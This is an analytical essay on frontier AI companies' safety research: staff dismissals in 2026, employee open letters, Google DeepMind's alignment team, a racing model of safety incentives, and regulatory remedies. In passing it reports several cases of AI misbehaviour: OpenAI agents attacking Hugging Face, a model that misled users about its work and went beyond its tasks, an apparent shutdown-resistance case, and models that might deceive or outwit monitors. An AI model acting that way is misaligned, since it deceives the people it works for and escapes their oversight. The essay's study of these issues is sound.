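Until 2024, former OpenAI employees who criticised the company risked losing their vested shares under its exit agreements. OpenAI could also stop former employees from ever selling their shares, though this power drew less attention. As of July 2025 the company had not given it up, according to the pseudonymous writer gwern in *openai mojo*. Shares that can't be sold bring in very little, so this threat could be nearly as effective as confiscation.

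In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. The signatories asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation. They also asked companies to protect staff who go public after other routes fail.

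Employees can also lose their jobs. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, as Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported. Both had worked on the Superalignment team. Aschenbrenner says the leak was a pretext and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board.

### The dismissals of October 2026

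On 1 October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models (The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*). The researchers were Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. All three had recently criticised the industry or OpenAI in public.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. The company gave him no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added (quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). Balesni said that OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied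 ever sharing the company's intellectual property, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

A week later the three published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They said Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before he shared anything (Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). They also said that Wang had accidentally clicked on a sensitive email and told an executive about it, that board members and senior executives knew of the researchers' outside contacts, and that none of the three was the source of a press report about new OpenAI models that would be harder to monitor (Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*).

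OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found clear violations of policy and "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". They denied that the company had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, and declined to describe the breach because OpenAI usually keeps employment matters private. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* printed the full statement.

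Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. The researchers have an interest in presenting their conduct well, and OpenAI's accusation is too vague for them to rebut. Some of the damage doesn't depend on who is right. The three wrote that their former colleagues had become "afraid to speak", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. They asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

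Clear rules about what employees may share matter for the embedded evaluators that OpenAI has promised to admit. These evaluators depend on employees to explain how a system works and where to look. If employees think a misjudged conversation could end their careers, they will probably share less than the rules allow.

OpenAI has also lost expertise it needs. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that Korbak and Balesni led an influential paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought. The company's chief scientist had warned a month earlier that this kind of monitoring was becoming less reliable.

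### A letter with more than a thousand names

Employees also acted together in 2026, on a much larger scale than in 2024. In July, staff at several frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement about automating AI research. They warned that capabilities might accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for pacing that work. The statement had 1,171 signatories in an early version and 1,386 by September.

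The statement's signatories included Dario Amodei, Jan Leike and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz attributes this broad support partly to careful wording, which let people sign without thinking that anyone should slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports disagreement among the signatories. Danny Sawyer of Google, for example, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction.

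The 2026 statement is good evidence that concern about the speed of development is widespread inside the companies, but weaker evidence that staff will put pressure on their employers. An employee risks little by signing something that the chief executive has also signed. The signatories also addressed the statement to a government, and did not ask any company for more alignment researchers, more compute or a delay. The 13 signatories of 2024, by contrast, asked companies to give up powers over their own staff.

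### How many people do this work

Wang used the statement to estimate the size of the workforce. She guessed that its 1,386 signatories made up 8 to 10% of all frontier company employees, which implies a total of about 13,900 to 17,300:

1,386 / 0.10 = 13,860

1,386 / 0.08 = 17,325

She called this a guess, and it covers every kind of job, including sales and product engineering. It can't be used to estimate the number of safety researchers, because people worried about the pace of AI were probably more likely to sign, whatever their job.

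Team sizes give a rough idea of scale. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed, and Resolution aims for 40 to 80. Such figures can't be added into a reliable total because they come from different years and some are only targets.

Any count also depends on who qualifies. Anthropic has moved more than 100 people into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. All of them would count as "safety staff", though perhaps only a few are researchers who study how to supervise superintelligence.

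### Whether leaving helps

Yoshua Bengio thinks that people who put safety first should leave frontier AI companies. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), he argued that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved, and he asked company researchers whether they were doing the same. He quoted Coxon's description of colleagues who accept the race as inevitable and try to make their own part of it safe.

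Bengio concedes that insiders have far more information and resources to do good with. He also has a stake in whether they leave, since he wants some of them to join LawZero. His offer gives them a practical alternative to staying, whereas researchers who quit in 2024 had fewer well-funded places to go.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has stayed, although he agrees with much of Coxon's warning. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He says that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and isn't on track to find one, but that it is "trying its best" (Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026)). He considers the risk from current models low and worries about what recursive self-improvement will produce. On that view, research can still make a difference, and the models worth studying are inside the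 companies. Ball's argument about access also supports staying.

OpenAI's record after the 2024 departures partly supports the case for staying. In May 2024 the company set up a Safety and Security Committee that included five senior technical staff. Obsolete found that by April 2025 only two of them still held the same or similar roles. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, and the company released GPT-4.1 without a safety report. OpenAI called its practices rigorous and said GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. The departures did not make the company visibly more careful, though competition might have led to the same decisions if everyone had stayed.

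Staying had not worked well either, since access to a model does not bring influence over what the company does with it. A co-founder of OpenAI co-led its Superalignment team, which still reportedly struggled to get chips. A former senior employee told Obsolete that, at one point before OpenAI moved him, Aleksander Mądry was "the only person in there with a safety-focused role who was empowered at ...".

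Coxon's exit is the best case for leaving. His posts drew more than 125 million views, and within days both Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to admit embedded evaluators. He deserves only part of the credit, because the Hugging Face attack had already put the companies under pressure. But a pretraining researcher with four months at Anthropic probably did more for outside scrutiny by resigning than he could have by staying. It helped that he had given up shares to leave, which made it hard to accuse him of promoting the company. Later resignations may attract less attention, and Robinson opened his essay by admitting that the genre had become a cliché.

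Some former employees have also founded organisations that a company could not, such as AVERI, which audits AI companies independently. But auditors need people inside the companies who will talk to them, as METR needed Korbak. Outside scrutiny would therefore suffer if everyone who cared about safety took Bengio's advice.

How strongly that advice applies depends on the job. Losing a capabilities researcher slows the company somewhat, at least until it hires a replacement, while losing an alignment researcher takes away some of its ability to notice problems as capabilities work continues. Researchers who need unreleased models may preserve more of their work by moving to another frontier company, as Leike did, than by joining a nonprofit. Those who work on theory or small open models give up much less by leaving the frontier companies.

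## Why company incentives work against this research, and what works for it

Researchers who stay at a frontier company depend on its executives for chips and colleagues, and those executives must also consider products, rivals and investors. The table shows how this has worked out in six cases. Google DeepMind is a useful contrast because its parent, Google, is large and profitable.

| Case | Source of money | Who controls compute | Form of commitment | Outside checks | Outcome |
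|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Superalignment team, 2023–24 | The company's budget | Executives, quarter by quarter | Public promise of 20% of the compute secured by July 2023 | None | Closed after ten months, reportedly with 1–2% of the company's compute |
| OpenAI since July 2026 | Sales and investors | Executives and research leaders | Shift of 5–10% of compute to safety, with no minimum | Outside reviews of one incident; embedded evaluators promised | Paused training and a cancelled release; share for long-term research unknown |
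| Anthropic | Sales and investors | Executives, under a board that a trust mostly elects | Training delay and 14-day wait, both voluntary | Embedded evaluators with limited access | Large published record; about 6% of R&D compute on safety in one week |
| Governments and foundations | Taxes and donations | The funded groups, on small budgets | Grants, some of them conditional | Funders' reviews | Too early to judge; little access to unreleased models |
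| Safe Superintelligence | Investors | The founders | A stated goal | None known | No known alignment publications |
| Google DeepMind | Google | Google's and DeepMind's leaders | A safety framework, with no published share of compute | Some joint research with the UK institute | Long published record, moving towards work on current models |

The outside groups have money set aside for this research but can't study the newest models. The companies can study them, but none has accepted a minimum level of long-term research that an outsider could enforce.

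### Google DeepMind's safety team

Rohin Shah leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, Google DeepMind's main group working on technical ways to reduce existential risk from AI. In 2024 DeepMind had between 30 and 50 people working on AGI alignment and frontier safety, depending on who is counted. That number grew 39% in 2023 and another 37% by August 2024. The Superalignment team had about 25 people when it closed.

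The team studies how to monitor a model's written reasoning, how to limit the harm a misaligned model could do, and how weak supervisors can train strong systems. Much of its work on the last problem is about debate. It also developed MONA, a training method that rewards a model for steps an overseer approves of in advance, regardless of their later results. Training therefore doesn't reward a plan that cheats over several steps, even if the overseer would never have noticed the cheating.

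*A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) lists the team's main results. Google was the first company to put a section on misalignment in its safety framework. The team helped build detectors that block misuse of Gemini, Google's main model, and is helping to add monitoring to the agents Google uses internally. It investigated a model that seemed to be resisting shutdown and found that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour. It has also advised on more than 70 pieces of outside research. This is the team's own account, but much of the research is public.

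The team used to work on ideas that might extend to superintelligence and avoid problems that mattered for the current Gemini, because those took a lot of effort and seemed unlike future risks. It now works closely with Gemini's developers because it thinks current models probably resemble the ones that will soon speed up AI research. Farquhar and Shah's *We're hiring! (July 2026)* describes the typical target as a system of roughly human intelligence that gains its advantage from things like speed. The team expects to spend more of its time putting research into practice, but plans to keep investing in the alignment of very powerful systems.

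Farquhar and Shah report strong support from leadership and "substantial amounts of compute", without giving a figure. Google can afford it, having pledged to spend up to $205 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI*. But the newspaper also reports that Google was months late with its most powerful model and was losing researchers to both rivals. In August, Google announced in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026) that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, was handing day-to-day control to Koray Kavukcuoglu. Kavukcuoglu is under pressure to deliver results quickly.

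Google also moved a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation, closer to its lobbyists. Some staff feared that this would make the team less independent and less able to spot risks in new models, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026). The team appears to be different from Shah's.

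A rich parent company can also drop a subsidiary's promises. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the agreement ruled out military use of its technology, by Hassabis's account. In 2025 Google removed its bans on weapons and surveillance work, and in 2026 it signed a contract with the Pentagon. Research scientist Alex Turner, who had sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal for contract limits, resigned after the company signed, as he recounts in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. A promise to fund alignment research would be no safer if it also depended on Google's goodwill.

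### Everyone benefits and one company pays

A way to control superintelligence would protect everyone, including people who paid nothing for it. Suppose a company spends $200 million developing one that reduces the expected damage from AI by $10 billion, and the company would have borne 1% of that damage. The world gains 50 times the cost, but the company saves itself only $100 million. Economists call such protection a public good and expect private companies to provide too little of it. Governments often pay for public goods, as Britain, Canada and Germany have started to do for this research.

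The public-good argument fits the cases only partly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all published alignment research, though a company worried about helping its rivals for free would keep its methods secret. Shah's team even passes project ideas to outsiders when the work doesn't need a company's resources. Publishing attracts recruits and improves a company's reputation, so the company gets some benefit from research its rivals can also use. A company about to build superintelligence would also need the method before anyone else did. Because the public-good argument applies to every frontier company, it is better at explaining why their budgets are small than why they differ.

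### Chips have other uses

Chips that run alignment experiments could instead train the next model or serve customers. This explains much of what former staff say happened to OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose requests for extra compute competed with the company's other work.

Google faces this conflict despite its profits, because a company that uses a chip for this research gives up what the chip would otherwise have earned. That amount may be highest where the most customers are waiting. Safe Superintelligence had no customers when it started, but it could still use its chips to make models more capable instead.

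Some alignment research, such as Anthropic's $18,000 weak-to-strong experiment, needs little compute. Testing whether a method works in the training of a frontier model is much more expensive, so a shortage of compute does the most harm when researchers need to find out whether a promising result from a small experiment holds at that scale.

### Managers reward what they can measure

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs in which an employer can measure only some of the tasks. If the employer pays for results on the measured tasks, the employee puts more effort into those and less into the others. For example, a teacher paid by test scores may spend less time teaching creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that a fixed wage can work better than performance pay in such jobs, and that an employer may benefit from putting the hard-to-measure tasks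 in a separate job.

A capabilities team can show its managers a better benchmark score within weeks, while an alignment team may not learn whether its work was any good until a superintelligence exists. Shah and Farquhar describe the same difficulty in tests for misalignment, where a project is usually "either important or tractable, but not both". Automated audits are tractable, but it is unclear how much they matter for existential risk. A test that a deceptive model could not fool would matter enormously, but Shah and Farquhar do not know how to build one.

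Holmström and Milgrom's theory would predict DeepMind's move towards Gemini, since a method that developers adopt is a visible result. The team gives a scientific reason for the move, and both explanations could be true. The team has at least kept some of the less measurable work going. In July 2026, most of its effort on helping weak supervisors was going into debate experiments it had not yet published.

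OpenAI tried something like this separation of jobs when it set up the Superalignment team. But the people who set the team's budget were also responsible for products, so the measured work could still draw resources away from it. This solution only works if the team also has its own budget.

Safe Superintelligence doesn't fit the theory well. It raised $8 billion with almost no measurable results, so investors will sometimes fund a distant goal if they trust the founder. They may also have been paying for the more capable models they expected the company to build along the way.

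### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of companies competing to develop powerful AI first. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ. It chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The highest score wins:

score = c − s

Only the winner's AI matters, and its chance of causing a disaster depends on the winner's safety level:

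chance of disaster = 1 − s

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 it doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. In equilibrium, no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

Suppose team A has a capability of 0.9, team B has 0.6, both know this, and e is 0.5. If A chose complete safety, its score would be −0.1. B could beat that with a safety level just under 0.7, which would give it nearly a 70% chance of success. If B let A win, it would get only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so B would cut its precautions and race.

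A therefore lowers its own safety until B no longer gains by overtaking it. With full knowledge of capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues show that the leader ends up at

s = (leader's capability − runner-up's capability) / e

or at 1 if the formula gives more than 1. Here that is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6, so the chance of disaster is 40%. To win at this point, B would need a safety level just under 0.3, worth 0.3 to it, and letting A win is also worth 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If e rises to 1, A's safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. If B then catches up to 0.85, the risk is 95%.

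Those figures are for particular capabilities. Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Setting | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | All teams know all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| The same with less enmity, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| The same as the first row, but capability matters more, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
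| The same as the first row, but with five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, risk is lowest when the teams know nothing about capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut precautions, and public rankings of AI models provide this information. Information about safety, such as proof that a rival is keeping its promises, could instead lead teams to take more precautions, but Armstrong's model does not cover it.

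The percentages are high mainly because a team without precautions always causes a disaster in this model. If it did so only 10% of the time, the risk could never exceed 10%, though teams would also have less reason to be careful. In the model, every precaution also slows a team down, the first team to finish takes the whole prize, and all teams know how dangerous their systems are. Real companies release one AI system after another, disagree about the danger, and can recover from coming second. The model is useful for seeing which conditions make a race worse, but not for forecasting the risk.

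It predicts that when e is 1, the leader spends its whole lead on safety and no more. This closely matches version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which provides for delay only while the company has a lead.

Other behaviour is also consistent with the race. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic saw no need to do the same, according to Constantin's *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, while both rivals were describing how they had slowed down.

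But OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down without a guarantee that anyone would follow, even though leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Their delays were short enough to preserve much of a lead of a few months, so they do not contradict the model. They show that companies will give up some of a lead to be cautious, even when no law requires it.

### Alignment that pays for itself

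Unlike the precautions in the racing model, RLHF made products better. A company that cared only about sales would have paid for that research, and its rivals would have had to copy it.

The same is true of other work in this field. Critics that catch bugs help sell coding tools, and a model that reports its failures honestly is more useful to a business. Monitoring lets a company use agents on tasks it would otherwise give to people. As a rough test, research needs protection if a company would stop paying for it upon learning that superintelligence was 50 years away.

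By that test, a company has little commercial reason to fund tests that would catch a model much better at deception than any on sale. The same is true of research on debate about questions with no answer key, proofs about how training behaves in systems more capable than today's, and research likely to conclude that the company should stop. Companies do fund some of this work, but when chips are short, no customer argues for giving them to these projects.

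Improving current models still helps with the long-term problem. If DeepMind's team is right that today's models resemble the first automated researchers, making today's models honest is progress towards trusting those researchers. But this covers only the first step, because the automated researchers would then have to align systems that nobody has sold or tested.

### What pushed companies towards safety in 2026

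OpenAI's behaviour changed most clearly after its agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now thinks frontier training should have no live internet access, and that it has its strongest models continually try to break out of its containment. Models must pass a safety review before each new stage of use. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

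The attack also influenced Anthropic. In September Amodei cited it as one of his two reasons for slowing down and wrote that every frontier company should act as if the attack had happened to them. But it can't explain why Anthropic started moving product engineers to security work in April, three months before OpenAI disclosed the attack. The growing hacking skills of Anthropic's models are a better explanation.

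Incidents mostly attract money for whatever would have prevented them. After July, that money went to secure sandboxes and monitoring. There has been no comparable accident to attract funding for research on supervising a system that can outwit its monitors, and by the time one happens, it may be too late to start the work.

Customer demand explains some company decisions better than accidents do. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it misled users about its work and went beyond its tasks, which are serious faults in an agent that a business leaves to work alone. As agents take on longer jobs, customers have more reason to pay for reliability. But they can only demand fixes for failures they notice, so a model that deceived them successfully would keep their business.

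Competition for researchers can both help and hurt safety work. It may be part of the reason OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, as Amodei's race-to-the-top argument would predict. However, The Straits Times reports that researchers left Google for Anthropic and OpenAI because those companies offered cutting-edge work and the chance to get rich from a coming stock market listing. A company that slows down too much may also lose the people it needs for safety work.

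No law required the delays of 2026. The prospect of stricter laws may have encouraged them, since a company that acts early can help shape the rules, but this motive is hard to separate from others. Amodei acknowledges that his calls for regulation have led to accusations of regulatory capture, in which a company influences the rules to serve its own interests.

Investors seem to have tolerated the slowdown more than they caused it. Before listing its shares, Anthropic warned investors that it would have to balance safety against commercial interests, and its voting rules gave shareholders little power to oppose a delay. At Google, heavy capital spending put more pressure on managers to deliver.

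Commercial motives don't fully explain the timing, either. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both say they became more worried as AI started to speed up its own development, and their companies did lose something from the delays. The incident, the models' new abilities and the leaders' worries explain most of the timing. They explain much less about what the companies would spend on superintelligence in a quiet year, because neither company has published that figure.

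### What the proposed remedies would change

A compute commitment would make it harder for managers to take chips away when a product needs them. It has to specify the total to which its percentage applies. The full headline of Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*, for example, misreported OpenAI's extra cost for monitoring some models as 20% of AI companies' resources.

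A company could promise, for example, that at least 3% of the chip-hours it uses each quarter will go to research on supervising models whose work people can't check. The promise would grow with the company, unlike OpenAI's 2023 promise. An auditor would need to see the total chip-hours, the types of chip and a list of the projects. Holmström and Milgrom's warning also applies here, because a company that measures only chip-hours may run wasteful experiments to meet its quota and neglect to hire people with better ideas. The auditor should therefore also report on staffing and on what the research found.

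Embedded evaluators would make such promises easier to check, but they would not change what a company gains by breaking them. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but a regulator backs those supervisors, while AI evaluators so far depend on the companies for access. OpenAI's decisions on risk may go to an internal advisory group, overseen by a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an evaluator who disagreed would still need someone with the power to act on the objection.

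Laws could supply that power and apply it to all companies at once. Amodei's November essay proposes five principles, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out in detail:

- Companies would assess risks when they start to train a frontier model and when they start to use it internally, as well as before release. They would also disclose serious incidents.
- A government body or an approved third party would test and audit the models. If the risk were unacceptable, the authorities could block a release, or even training and internal use.
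- Independent evaluators would have access close to that of employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and a regulator could extend the wait.
- Models that reached a certain level of capability would have to meet matching safety standards, and the authorities could stop the training of those that did not.

The last principle would help alignment research the most, although none of the five requires a company to fund any. If a company cannot train or sell its next model until it shows that it can supervise that model, research on supervision becomes part of the cost of making the product. Its managers would then have the same reason to pay for this research as they had to pay for RLHF. This depends on regulators having a test that a deceptive model can't pass, which the research has yet to produce.

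Weak rules would give companies a reason to produce paperwork. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that any wording of the requirement would keep a determined company from gaming it. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, but works by a separate policy. Hassabis proposed an American standards body for frontier AI in July 2026. Nate Soares objected that the proposal included no plan for what to do after the body found a dangerous model, as Mowshowitz reports in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*. Amodei's version would at least let the authorities stop a dangerous model.

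He also wants to keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have complied with the safety rules. That would address the problem in the $200 million example by making companies pay for more of the damage they risk. Liability works best for harm of ordinary size, because no company could pay for a catastrophe and there might be no survivors to sue it.

Coordinated pacing would deal with the race itself. In the earlier example, teams A and B have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and e is 0.5. If they race, A's success is worth 0.6 to A and 0.3 to B, on average. If both agree on complete safety, A still wins, and the values rise to 1 and 0.5. Both gain, but B is tempted to cheat, because a safety level just under 0.7 would let it win and be worth nearly 0.7 to it. An agreement therefore needs inspectors who can quickly detect when a team lowers its standards. If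 e is 1, the agreement is worth nothing to B, so a rival this bitter would have to be compelled or offered something else.

Pacing has support among AI companies, but they lack a clear way to do it. Altman, Musk and Hassabis all backed Amodei's September proposal, according to Alberto, who writes The Algorithmic Bridge newsletter. Amodei concedes that some useful agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts what rivals may agree on. President Trump rejected the slowdown at the time, and China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The two governments have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed, but it doesn't restrict AI training.

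Researchers would also have to use the time gained this way to advance alignment. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if they did. But a pacing agreement that limited only capabilities would free many chips and engineers, and companies could put all of them into cheaper products. To fund research on superintelligence, the agreement would have to set a minimum for that research and have an auditor check that companies met it.
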